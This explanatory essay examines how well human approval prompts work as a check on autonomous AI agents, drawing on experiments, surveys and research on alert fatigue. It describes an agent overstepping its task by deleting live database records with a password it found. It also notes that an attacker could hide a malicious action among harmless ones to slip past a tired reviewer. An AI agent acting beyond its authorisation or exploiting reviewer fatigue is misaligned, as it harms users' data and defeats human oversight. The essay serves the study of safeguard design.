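# Why last-moment human approval is a weak control point for autonomous agents

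## What last-moment approval is and the argument against relying on it

Last-moment approval is a safeguard in which an AI system stops just before it acts, asks a person for a yes or a no, and waits for the answer. It is one of the most common safeguards on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. An agent may ask before it sends a message, pays for a flight or deletes a file. In principle, this gives a person the final decision on every action that matters. In practice, how much safety it provides depends on how people handle the requests and whether another safeguard could have dealt with the danger sooner.

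### How a permission prompt interrupts an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 post from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use" instead of following a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic divides an agent into four parts. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule never to submit an expense claim without the user's confirmation. The tools are the services the model can use. The environment is where the agent runs, which determines the files and systems it can reach.

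A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a request that names a tool and the values to use with it, for example to run a particular command or send a message to a particular address. This request is called a tool call, and ordinary software outside the model carries it out. The permission prompt, which asks a person for last-moment approval, appears after the request is made and before it is carried out. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes software that compares each tool call with a policy the developer can configure and halts the agent if the call needs a decision. Strands Agents, another toolkit, checks whether a call is on the allowed list, then whether it counts as trusted, and asks a person to approve it only if neither is true. The approver therefore sees only the calls left over after applying rules that someone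 wrote earlier.

### One task, and the places where a person could act

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a test database by removing duplicate customer records and some tables left over from old experiments. The test database is separate from the live one that customers depend on. But months ago, a colleague copied data from the live database and left its address and password in a settings table, which the agent finds while looking around. The agent deletes the duplicates, but a scheduled job copies them back from the live database. The agent traces them to their source and decides to delete them there, using the password it found. It proposes a command that would remove several thousand live records, and a permission prompt appears on the developer's screen.

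This is overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for, and it involves no attacker. Something similar happened in July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the loss to overly loose sandbox settings that let the agent write to production systems during development work. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent's actions can reach.

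In the invented case, people had several chances to prevent or repair the damage. The earliest was when they chose what the agent could access. They could have given it an account that worked only on the test database, deleted the stray password, or blocked the test machine from connecting to the live system. Either deleting the password or blocking the connection would have prevented the damage, but the restricted account alone would not have, because the agent found a second way in.

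Plan approval comes next, where a person approves or rejects the agent's proposed course of work before it starts. Anthropic offers this as Plan Mode in Claude Code, its coding agent. The company's reason is that on a task with dozens of actions, repeated prompts cause friction and users sometimes tune them out. In this case, though, the plan would have looked fine (list the tables, find the duplicates, delete them, check the result), because the live database became involved only after the work had started. Plan approval would have helped if the plan had also limited the agent to the test database and software had enforced that limit.

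Live supervision means watching the agent work, with the power to interrupt. A developer who followed the whole run would have had two warnings before the dangerous command, one when the agent opened the settings table and one when the duplicates came back. Supervision requires the person's attention for the whole run. Unlike an agent waiting for approval, a supervised agent continues if the person does nothing.

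The last-moment approval comes next, when the developer says yes or no to the one delete command. If the developer says yes, the only control left is review afterwards, which means reading the log, noticing that customers are missing and restoring them from a backup. That works only if a recent backup exists and the agent could not reach it too.

### What "upstream" means

An upstream control is a safeguard that people put in place before the agent proposes a risky action, through the system's design, permissions, or monitoring. It is upstream because people decided on it beforehand, even if it takes effect only when the agent acts. For example, a network rule may stop the agent when it tries to connect, but people decided to block the connection during set-up.

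Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, draw a related distinction between where a failure becomes visible and where the condition that enabled it entered the system. They divide an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. They argue that treating every risky action as a fault in the agent's reasoning at run time hides the point where control was possible. In the database case, the failure appeared during operation, but the stray password and the open connection had been there since deployment.

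Two cases fall on both sides of this distinction. One is the "always allow" button in many permission prompts. A person who clicks it approves a single command and also sets a rule for all the later ones. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, recommends limiting each such grant to a specific command, parameter shape or resource. AWS warns that a grant without those limits in effect removes human oversight from a whole class of operations.

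An automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks each action in place of a person, is harder to classify. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex. When an action would cross the boundary of Codex's sandbox, a separate agent makes the decision that the user used to make. In August 2026, Anthropic made its own version the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans, as the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Such a reviewer acts as late as a human approver, and it doesn't change what the agent can reach. According to OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions"), a Chinese-language guide to the available modes, changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox. But an automated reviewer still counts as an upstream control,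 because people set it up beforehand and can test it on many cases before they rely on it. If it outperforms a human approver, that is evidence about who should review the actions, but it does not yet show that acting earlier works better.

### How products use approval, and why

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, combined approval with a form of enforced supervision. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the model to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. In sensitive settings, such as when the agent was logged into a bank account, a "watch mode" paused the work whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI listed both measures as safeguards against the agent's own mistakes and against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the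 agent will read.

The agent learned to ask for approval through training, so it could fail to ask. In OpenAI's tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which the company considers an underestimate, and in 100% of financial transactions. These figures don't measure how well people answered.

The product is no longer available, and its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. But the approval step is still in use. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes confirmations before actions that could be hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. Permission to visit a website does not cover what the agent does there. Users can close the computer and leave the task running until it needs their input, so the person who answers the prompt may not have seen any of the work that led to it.

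On Amazon's Bedrock service, the developer of each application chooses which actions need the user's approval. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* gives the example of an assistant that handles employees' time off. The assistant looks up a leave balance without asking. Booking, changing or cancelling leave alters a database, so the employee first sees the proposed request and presses Confirm or Reject. A second mode, return of control, also lets the employee correct the details, such as a start date that falls on a Sunday. Amazon closed this version of the service to new customers in July 2026, but its replacement follows the same pattern. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* explains that the agent pauses and hands the tool call to the customer's own software, which deals with the user and returns the answer.

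Wang and colleagues examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found some form of approval during the run in 15 of them. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, and 14 let them write policies for it. Most products, then, already combine approval with upstream controls, and the open question is how much to rely on each.

Developers like approval because it is simple to build, requiring only a pause and a yes or no. Users can also see it working, which can reassure them. Mistral, the French AI company, promises in *Safety and approvals*, the guide to its own agent, that "nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it". Approval also leaves a record, and AWS recommends logging who approved what and when, partly to satisfy auditors.

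Wang and colleagues argue forcefully for another, better reason: whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user wants, and a request like "fix this bug" leaves most of that out. A second model can guess at the missing part, but only the user knows it, so on this view people must stay involved in some way. However, the same paper harshly criticizes how approval works today, and its argument supports any channel through which people express what they want, including boundaries they set beforehand, without favoring approval at the last moment.

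### What a useful approval requires

A permission prompt can prevent harm only if the approver notices that it calls for a real decision, understands it, and has time to think. In the database case, understanding it means seeing that the command points at live records. AWS calls it an anti-pattern to show reviewers the proposed action without the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, because the review then becomes a formality. AWS also suggests setting a time limit for the answer and, if nobody responds, using a safe fallback, which typically means blocking the operation.

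The approver also has to be able to refuse. A "no" button is not quite enough if refusing means missing a deadline, or if the approver has no authority over the task. The refusal also has to take effect. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* specifies that Bedrock does not run a denied function. But denying one command does not rule out a differently worded command with the same result, and an agent still trying to remove the duplicates may well propose one.

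A failure at any of these five points lets the harmful action through. If each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. The true figure could be higher or lower, and the conditions are surely not independent. A tired approver, for example, is likely to miss the prompt's importance and to misread it. The log records the same "approved" whether the developer studied the command for five minutes or clicked without reading.

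### The argument in six premises

The case against relying on last-moment approval rests on six claims.

1. Approvers catch little. When people answer permission prompts, their catch rate (the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer stops) is low.
2. Repetition dulls them. Most prompts concern harmless actions, and people who see a great many of them stop reading. This is alert fatigue.
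3. They have lost track of the system. By the time the prompt arrives, the approver no longer knows what the agent has done, or why it wants to do this next.
4. The prompt omits what matters. It may show a delete command in full and still leave out the fact that makes the command dangerous, such as which database it will reach.
5. Their presence misdirects blame. After a failure, attention goes to the person who clicked yes, and away from whoever left the password in the table or the connection open.
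6. Earlier controls do more. The same effort prevents more harm if it goes into design, permissions and monitoring set up in advance.

The conclusion is that last-moment approval is a weak main safeguard, not that it is useless. Approvers may miss problems because the prompts are repetitive, because they have lost track of what the agent is doing, or because the prompts omit information. These explanations may compete or overlap, and they call for different remedies. Fewer prompts would help if repetition is the main trouble, but not if the prompts leave out the crucial fact. The claim about blame could hold even where approvers do fairly well, because it concerns what organisations learn from the failures that remain.

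The argument depends most on the last premise, because a check that stopped only one harmful action in five would still be worth relying on if nothing else stopped more. Upstream controls require somebody to foresee the danger, and in the database example nobody remembered the password. Each of the six premises is an empirical claim that could be false, or true only in certain settings. The evidence on each follows.

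## How often human approvers stop a dangerous agent action

The largest direct test of how often approvers stop dangerous commands comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to justify making its automated reviewer, auto mode, the default in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's announcement of the change, the company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment set up for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command never ran anything harmful. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

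The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it has to be about the design of the experiment.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. Alert fatigue could explain the testers' decline but not most of their misses, because they let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, some of the decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

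### Adding a person behind an automated reviewer

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused 6 that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

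Using both checks improves on the software reviewer alone only if the person catches commands that the software misses. The testers refused 13.6% of commands overall, so if their errors were independent of the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught 6, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked.

If the sessions are independent, a shortfall that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. They may not be independent, because Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, and a handful could account for most of the reviewer's misses. Some overlap is still to be expected, because anyone who reads a command that wipes a whole disk can see the danger, while both people and models struggle to spot a danger that lies in one obscure option.

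This problem also occurs in software engineering without AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build and test software, cites Knight and Leveson's finding that teams working independently still make correlated mistakes. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. The paper argues that people and models have reason to fail differently because they learn differently, but that measurement is needed to tell whether a given person's errors are independent of a given machine's.

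In Anthropic's data, a person checking everything the reviewer allowed would have raised the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the person's errors had been fully independent of the reviewer's, the rate would still have reached only 90.5%. The gain was small mainly because the testers caught so little, and overlapping errors then removed more than half of the 1.5 points they could have added. The person would also still have to answer nearly all the prompts that the reviewer was meant to spare them.

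Another arrangement is to show the person only the commands that the reviewer blocks, so that they can approve the legitimate ones. This could stop fewer dangerous commands than the testers stopped alone. The testers had approved 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer blocked, or 85%. If people overruled the reviewer that readily, the two checks together would stop only 137 dangerous commands. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because people should take more care over a command that arrives with a warning than over one in a run of routine prompts. Still, it matters whether the person or the reviewer makes the final decision. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, Anthropic has removed the option of approving a blocked command within auto mode, so the user has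 to switch modes or run the command personally.

### Approval rates and base rates

Anthropic also reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it.

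Approval rates are hard to interpret without the base rate, the share of proposed actions that are harmful. If one action in a thousand is harmful, an approver who never made a mistake would approve 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users approve.

Suppose that users receive 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful, and refuse 300. Their approval rate is 97% whether those refusals include all 10 harmful actions or none of them, so the catch rate could be anything from zero to 100%. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which prompts were harmful, which is why the experiment planted a harmful one.

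The figure of 10 in 10,000 is invented, but harmful actions do seem to be rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls made by its customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Many of those would be harmless too, such as an ordinary email to a customer. (Reversible actions can also do harm, so 0.8% is not strictly an upper limit.)

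At the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, people would stop one or two of the ten harmful actions among the example's 10,000 prompts. According to Anthropic's earlier post, the automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. At those rates, it would stop about eight of the ten harmful actions and also block about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six of its blocks would be false alarms. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would see a real danger about one time in six, rather than one time in a thousand. That is a far more reasonable demand on someone's attention, provided they don't approve the blocked commands without checking them.

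The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are quite willing to say no, but not that they catch more danger in plans, because people reject plans for many reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they step in while an agent is working. The most common answers were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) and that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers probably also judge plans mainly by whether they want the work done that way. That is useful oversight, but it means the 39% can't be compared with the testers' 13.6% as a measure of danger caught.

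The production figures also leave out the prompts that users have switched off. As of June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting at least some shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks altogether. Users have no chance to refuse actions that run without a prompt, so a catch rate measured on prompts overstates what approval achieves across all of an agent's actions.

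### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment to support a product decision it had already made. The announcement summarizes the results but omits the commands, and this omission matters more for the reviewer's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%. Anthropic designed the reviewer to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a set of "clearly dangerous" commands probably contains many such actions. Other dangers are much harder to see in the command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approving coding agents' actions, uses a benchmark that pairs each dangerous task with a safe one. The two tasks have the same request and command and differ only in the tool that the command runs, so a reviewer that reads only the request and the command cannot tell them apart.

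The experiment also measured only how often reviewers blocked dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate shows that Anthropic's reviewer does not block everything, but that figure comes from a different test, and Anthropic gives no matching figure for how often the testers refused harmless commands.

The main worry about the human result is that the testers had little reason to care. They were not working on their own code, and approving the command had no consequences for them. Some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own customer records were at risk would have a stronger motive to read the prompt, so the experiment may underestimate how carefully people check when the work matters to them.

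Other features of the design have the opposite effect. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often isn't. As Anthropic's earlier post explains, an overeager agent's action usually looks like sensible problem-solving that has gone beyond what the user authorised. The delete command in the database example would have looked sensible in this way, because the developer had asked the agent to delete duplicates.

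Some evidence comes from real work, where users had something to lose. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for was more than twice as common under manual approval as under auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The experiment measured typical approvers, so it provides little evidence about careful ones. Anthropic seems to accept this. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and it conceded in an earlier post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The recommendation is consistent with the results if careful reviewers do much better than the average tester, but it is less helpful to an organisation that can't tell which of its approvers are careful.

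No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. Willison, in the best-known outside comment, accepts that constant confirmation requests do not produce safe behaviour. He points out that the reviewer still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Independent studies of related questions mostly reach similar conclusions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, so careful code review did not reliably mean careful review of actions. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others), and this association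 held after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. These figures are self-reported and can't be used to calculate how often approvers catch dangerous actions, but few people would exaggerate their own carelessness.

In a laboratory study of finished code rather than permission prompts, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) had 36 programmers check an agent's work. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code met all the requirements.

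Some approvers do much better than Anthropic's testers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment with 113 people who had no software background, in which those who approved each action separately blocked well over a third of the overreach. But overreach was common, making up 7 of the 18 actions they saw, and they had practised on examples beforehand. The 13.6% is therefore best read as an estimate for rare dangers in a long run of routine coding prompts. Other tests of that situation would most likely also find a low catch rate, though the exact number would change with different people or commands.

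### What people noticed when an agent was compromised

People can refuse a harmful action only if they notice that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether 303 participants would notice problems when working with compromised agents, which an attacker had turned against their users. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing travel options. In every task, something about the agent's work was wrong or harmful to the user. Most participants used AI often, and about two in five worked in IT or another technical job.

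The paper's two best-known figures are the shares of participants who perceived the problem (8.6%) and who identified it (2.7%). After the tasks, the researchers asked neutral questions, such as whether the participant had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They generously counted an answer of "yes" or "unsure" as perceiving the problem. To count as identifying it, a participant also had to describe correctly what had happened. The 8.6% figure is more relevant to approval because an approver may not need to identify the problem, and a vague suspicion is enough reason to press "no" or ask a question. Even so, some people who feel uneasy would still approve the action.

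Both figures come from only one of three groups, the one that saw a single warning at the start of the study. A second group saw a small reminder beside every response from the agent, and 20.0% of them perceived a problem. In the third group, an alert interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. Of this group, 25.0% perceived a problem and 17.2% identified it. Across all three groups, 14.1% perceived a problem. The paper's summary gives 8.6% as the result for all 303 participants, which understates how well they did.

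The paper is also inconsistent about its numbers. It describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results table lists groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the overall rate of 14.1% matches only the table's group sizes. It also reports that 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, perceived an attack, a figure that may be higher because each person had three chances to do so. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, though the differences between the groups are still worth taking seriously.

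Before the tasks, about three in four participants said that they often check an AI system's output, and a similar share felt confident that they could spot problems, but the confident participants did no better than the rest. Participants rated a medical task as the one where an error would be most serious, but noticed only 7.3% of the problems in it.

The alert is the part of this study most like a permission prompt, because it stopped the work at the right moment and required a response. It helped, but three in four people who received it still reported nothing unusual. Its effect varied by task. When participants used an agent to search the web, the share who perceived a problem rose from about 10% with the opening warning to 50% with the alert. When they compared travel options, it rose only from about 8% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of checking, because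 a person can look at a search result quickly but has to work through an itinerary in detail to find a problem.

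## Alert fatigue: why repeated prompts stop being read

Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. Clinicians and computer users who see frequent warnings similarly become less attentive to them, which researchers call alert fatigue.

Alert fatigue could have at least four causes. One is habituation, in which people automatically respond less to a repeated stimulus, though the response partly recovers after a rest. People can also learn that alerts are usually false and stop acting on them. A third cause is overload, when alerts arrive faster than anyone can evaluate them. Finally, people are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Changing how alerts look might counter habituation, for example, but it would not give an overloaded person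 more time.

### Drug alerts and clinical reminders

Medical software warns clinicians when a prescription could interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts, according to research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

Ancker and colleagues examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine. They accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and the median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders. Each additional reminder per visit went with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one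 for the same patient rose by five percentage points. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so the amount of work does not seem to be the cause.

The researchers also looked for habituation, which would lead clinicians to accept a new reminder less and less often over time. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination, and by late in the season many patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule habituation out, and in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

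The 30% figure is weaker evidence of inattention than it looks, because acceptance can fall even when clinicians read every reminder carefully. If each visit produces one reminder worth acting on, a careful clinician will accept all of the reminders when there is one per visit, half when there are two, and a third when there are three. A smaller study that Ancker and colleagues describe avoids this problem because expert reviewers judged which overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

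Many overrides are appropriate, because clinicians know things about their patients that aren't in the record. The 49–96% range is therefore not a miss rate, and neither is the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts. Permission prompts look worse than drug alerts in one respect, because a drug alert appears when software has found a possible problem, while an agent that asks before every command gives the user no reason to think that any particular command is unusual.

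More recent reviews mostly find the same problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own accounts and compared different nurses at one time, so it can't show that the extra alerts caused the difference. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately switched alarms off, much as some developers bypass permission checks.

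The timing of alerts may matter as well as their number. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and having no interest in the unrelated update that an alert requested. Permission prompts also tend to arrive while the user is thinking about something else.

### Habituation to security warnings

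Computer security warnings are closer to permission prompts, and researchers have measured actual misses by deciding in advance which requests were dangerous. The most thorough study is *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018), which reports two experiments.

In the first experiment, 15 people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner for five days, looking at pictures of software, including 40 security warnings that each appeared four times a day. With repetition, activity fell in brain regions that process images, and participants' eyes rested on fewer points of each warning. The response partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. It declined less for warnings whose appearance kept changing, through a red background, a symbol or movement.

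The second experiment tested whether people's decisions changed too. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded apps to their own phones from a store the researchers had built. The researchers told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and quizzed them to make sure they knew the list. The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, and more than a third contained a forbidden permission. The share of risky apps refused fell from 87% to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings varied in appearance.

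Rarity can't explain this decline, because the dangerous requests were common. Some students may have learned that accepting a risky app did them no harm, but that applied equally to both groups. Since varying the appearance alone cut the drop from 32 points to 11, habituation probably accounts for much of it. Even 55% is about four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. That gap is less surprising because the students knew exactly what to look for and saw it often.

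Vance and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment that closely resembles Anthropic's. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed online participants the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its contents. Only 14% immediately recognised the change. In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the proportion who recognised a change to a third.

People may have stopped paying attention before they see their first permission prompt. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different kind of response. This carryover might help explain why Anthropic's testers missed so much early in their sessions, since most computer users have already clicked through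 thousands of dialog boxes.

Evidence about people who supervise agents is more mixed. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people reviewing code changes written by agents. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. However, 35% of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points approved less often. Rising approval could also mean that the agents had improved or that reviewers had learned when to trust them. The paper favours habituation as the explanation because reviewers also put less effort into their comments. But *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which also found rising approval, did not find that the language of reviewers' comments deteriorated as expected.

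### Missing what rarely appears

In visual search research, the low-prevalence effect is people's tendency to miss a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag, more often when it rarely appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found people missed the target 7% of the time when it was in half of the images, but 30% of the time when it was in only 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

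When targets are rare, people mainly demand stronger evidence before reporting one, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They do not seem to lose the ability to recognise the target, though they may also stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), who tested 60 people for *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a simpler explanation, attributing the misses mainly to wandering attention.

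Harmful agent actions are probably at least as rare as Wolfe's 1%, so approvers should be prone to the same error, but the size of the effect is hard to predict. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which people shifted their threshold only if they were told whether each answer was right. Approvers rarely get such explicit feedback, but they do see that nothing bad happened after the last hundred approvals, which may have the same effect. People may also be less prone to this error when the task is easy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that this was because errors were low overall. Reading a single command is also rather different from scanning a cluttered image.

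### How many alarms a person can handle

Operators of chemical plants and power stations also respond to alarms while doing other work, and their industries have set limits on alarm rates. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and the American standard ISA-18.2. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets for normal operation. An operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two in that time is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the process recover before dealing with the next alarm. The trade magazine *Chemical Engineering* notes that these limits rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped to write them, so they are closer to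 informed rules of thumb than experimental findings.

Many plants far exceed recommended alarm rates. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with actual averages of 1,200 in oil and gas and 2,000 in power generation. It also describes the gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

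Over an eight-hour day, the industrial target of one alarm every ten minutes comes to 48 alarms, and the maximum of two comes to 96. Anthropic says that developers using Claude Code make "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day through permission prompts. A developer who answers 30 prompts is within the target, but one who answers 200 is at about twice the maximum. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents' handling of files, describes users who turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds in a single session.

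The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because an alarm means something in the plant needs fixing, while a prompt may need only a few seconds' thought. The reasoning behind the industrial limit applies to prompts better than the number does, because in both cases the person needs enough time to respond properly. If reading a prompt carefully takes half a minute, 200 prompts a day take an hour and forty minutes. Few developers would spend that long, especially on prompts that are hard to understand.

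### When asking more makes an agent less safe

If each request tires the reviewer a little, asking about harmless actions leaves less attention for the harmful ones. Turan (2026) explores this idea in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a computer simulation with no human reviewers.

Turan starts with 125 agent actions, labelled by hand, of which 83 count as dangerous because they need approval or should not run at all. An automated guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and a threshold determines which ones go to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews reaches a limit, the reviewer's capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every further review, until it reaches 20%. If *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the capacity, the chance of a catch is

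max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, but the catch rate falls to half by the 50th and is one in five from the 65th onward. Dangerous actions get through either because the guard didn't flag them for review or because the reviewer was too tired to catch them. Lowering the threshold for flagging actions reduces the first kind of miss but increases the second, so the best setting is somewhere in between.

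| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Danger let through at the best setting | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25 let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent 26% of routine actions did not let it through until there were about 100 harmless ones.

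These results follow directly from the fatigue curve, which Turan acknowledges was assumed, not measured. Unlike the simulated reviewers, real ones make mistakes even when fresh and recover somewhat after a rest. About two-thirds of the simulated actions are dangerous, whereas real agents mostly propose harmless ones, so the best setting for ordinary work would presumably involve far fewer prompts. The simulation shows that more prompts can reduce safety if people tire in roughly this way, but it can't show how many are too many.

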